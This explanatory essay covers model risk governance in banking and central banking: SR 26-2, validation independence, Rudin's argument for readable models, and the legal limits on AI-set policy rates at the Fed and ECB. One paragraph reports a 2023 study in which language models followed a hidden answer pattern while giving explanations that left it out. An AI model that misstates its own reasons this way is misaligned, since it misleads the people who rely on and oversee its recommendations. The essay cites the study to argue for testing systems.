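In April 2011 the Fed and another American regulator issued SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong. The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who did not build the model and have enough influence to get it changed. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026.

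The successor, SR 26-2, keeps the requirement for expertise, independence and standing. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. A bank can use an opaque model, but someone independent has to test it. Where evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, validators may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

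The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It covers machine-learning models such as random forests, but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Regulators plan to ask for information on such models, according to the accountancy firm KPMG. Singapore's central bank took a broader approach in October 2026, when it issued guidelines on the responsible use of AI. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reports that these guidelines let financial institutions adapt their methods to their risks.

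None of these rules applies to a central bank's own monetary policy models, and central banks meet the American standard only in part. The Bank of England now compares its forecasts with outcomes and publishes the code. It has also brought in outsiders several times to review its forecasting, but the two most recent reviews, by Stockton and Bernanke, came twelve years apart. At the Fed, staff revise the main models without a formal process. At the ECB, two of the four people who assessed the inflation forest in 2026 had helped to build it, which falls short of independent challenge.

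The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by a group of central banks from the Americas, including the Fed, recommends something close to the commercial standard. The staff who use an AI system would manage its risks and watch for changes in the data, a second group would challenge their assessment, and auditors would check both. The report also advises central banks to start with non-critical uses. Chapman and colleagues report "solid progress" on such governance at the Bank of Canada, though three of the four worked there.

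Outsiders can do little to check the Fed's decisions on monetary policy, because federal law bars Congress's audit office from auditing them. The office did examine the models in the Fed's stress tests of commercial banks in 2016, and found that the Fed managed the risks of individual models better than the risks of all the models working together.

### Readable models or explanations afterwards

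Validators of an opaque model usually rely on explanations calculated after the fact, such as the Shapley values that the ECB uses for its forest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should instead build models that are readable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

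Suppose that a network sets the policy rate as follows when there is no output gap.

| Inflation | Rate set by the network | Rate implied by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

According to the explanation, the network raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. This is accurate when inflation is near the target, but it would badly mislead the committee about what the network will do if inflation reaches 5 per cent. A careful user could find the problem by running the network at 5 per cent, but would first have to think of testing that case.

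Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example predicts whether people in Florida will be arrested again within two years. A rule of a few lines, using age, sex and the number of earlier offences, was about as accurate as a commercial program that could draw on more than a hundred facts. Her claim is strongest for data organised into meaningful variables, as most macroeconomic data are. *Will scarce data on rare events…* (2023), from UCL's Department of Statistical Science, likewise favours readable models because they can beat AI when samples are small.

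Others doubt that readability is as clear or as necessary as Rudin suggests. Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2016 that a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. FRB/US, with its 380 equations, has the same problem. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, because experience and trials showed that it worked. But medical researchers can compare a drug with a placebo across thousands of patients, while a central bank can't run such a trial because it has only one economy.

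Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, says that financial authorities should stop insisting on explainable models, because competition forces banks to adopt AI whether or not anyone can explain it. This is a practical argument about private firms, but the Fed has no competitor setting the dollar's policy rate, so it can wait for a model it understands. Danielsson himself, in an earlier paper with Uthemann, wanted the authorities' AI to explain its conclusions and report their accuracy.

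Language models can now write fluent reasons for a recommendation, but these may not be the reasons that produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, much like the shoppers with the stockings. Asking a system for its reasons is therefore no substitute for testing it.

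### From advice to a binding decision

A central bank could use such a system in three ways, which differ in what happens when the committee does nothing.

| Role of the system | If the committee does nothing | What present law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The old rate stays | Allowed at the Fed and the ECB |
| Default with override | The system's rate takes effect | Doubtful at both, unless the committee votes on each rate |
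| Binding decision | The system's rate takes effect and the committee cannot stop it | Would need an act of Congress or a change to the EU treaties |

When a system's recommendation is the default, members have to justify overriding it but not accepting it. A member who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will take the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system. Members may therefore override it too rarely, even if they are free to do so. But because they can still override it, the default doesn't provide the commitment that Kydland and Prescott wanted, which would require the system's decisions to be binding.

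Hackley (1972) notes in *The Status of the Federal Reserve System in the Federal Government* that Congress created the US rate-setting committee in 1933 as a purely advisory body, and that it has had the power to decide since 1936. The committee's own rules allow it to delegate decisions in special circumstances, but only to its members. The Fed's Board, which sets the interest rate paid on banks' reserves, cannot delegate functions "pertaining principally to monetary and credit policies", according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Board’s Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority*. The statute on govinfo allows the Board to delegate other functions to administrative law judges, Board members, employees and the regional Federal Reserve Banks.

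These provisions do not stop members from voting for whatever rate a system recommends at every meeting. Members would still have to record their reasons, and nobody has tested whether "the system recommended it" is enough. Since courts are unlikely to intervene, Congress would have to decide whether to accept that reason.

The ECB's statute gives decisions on key interest rates to its Governing Council, made up of the bank's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. The Council may delegate some powers to the Executive Board, but the statute doesn't provide for delegating them to a machine. In a 2015 case about bond purchases, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ECB has broad discretion but must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. A Council that adopted an opaque system's recommendation without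 its own analysis would probably fail that test. Making such a system's decisions binding would require a treaty change ratified by all 27 member states.
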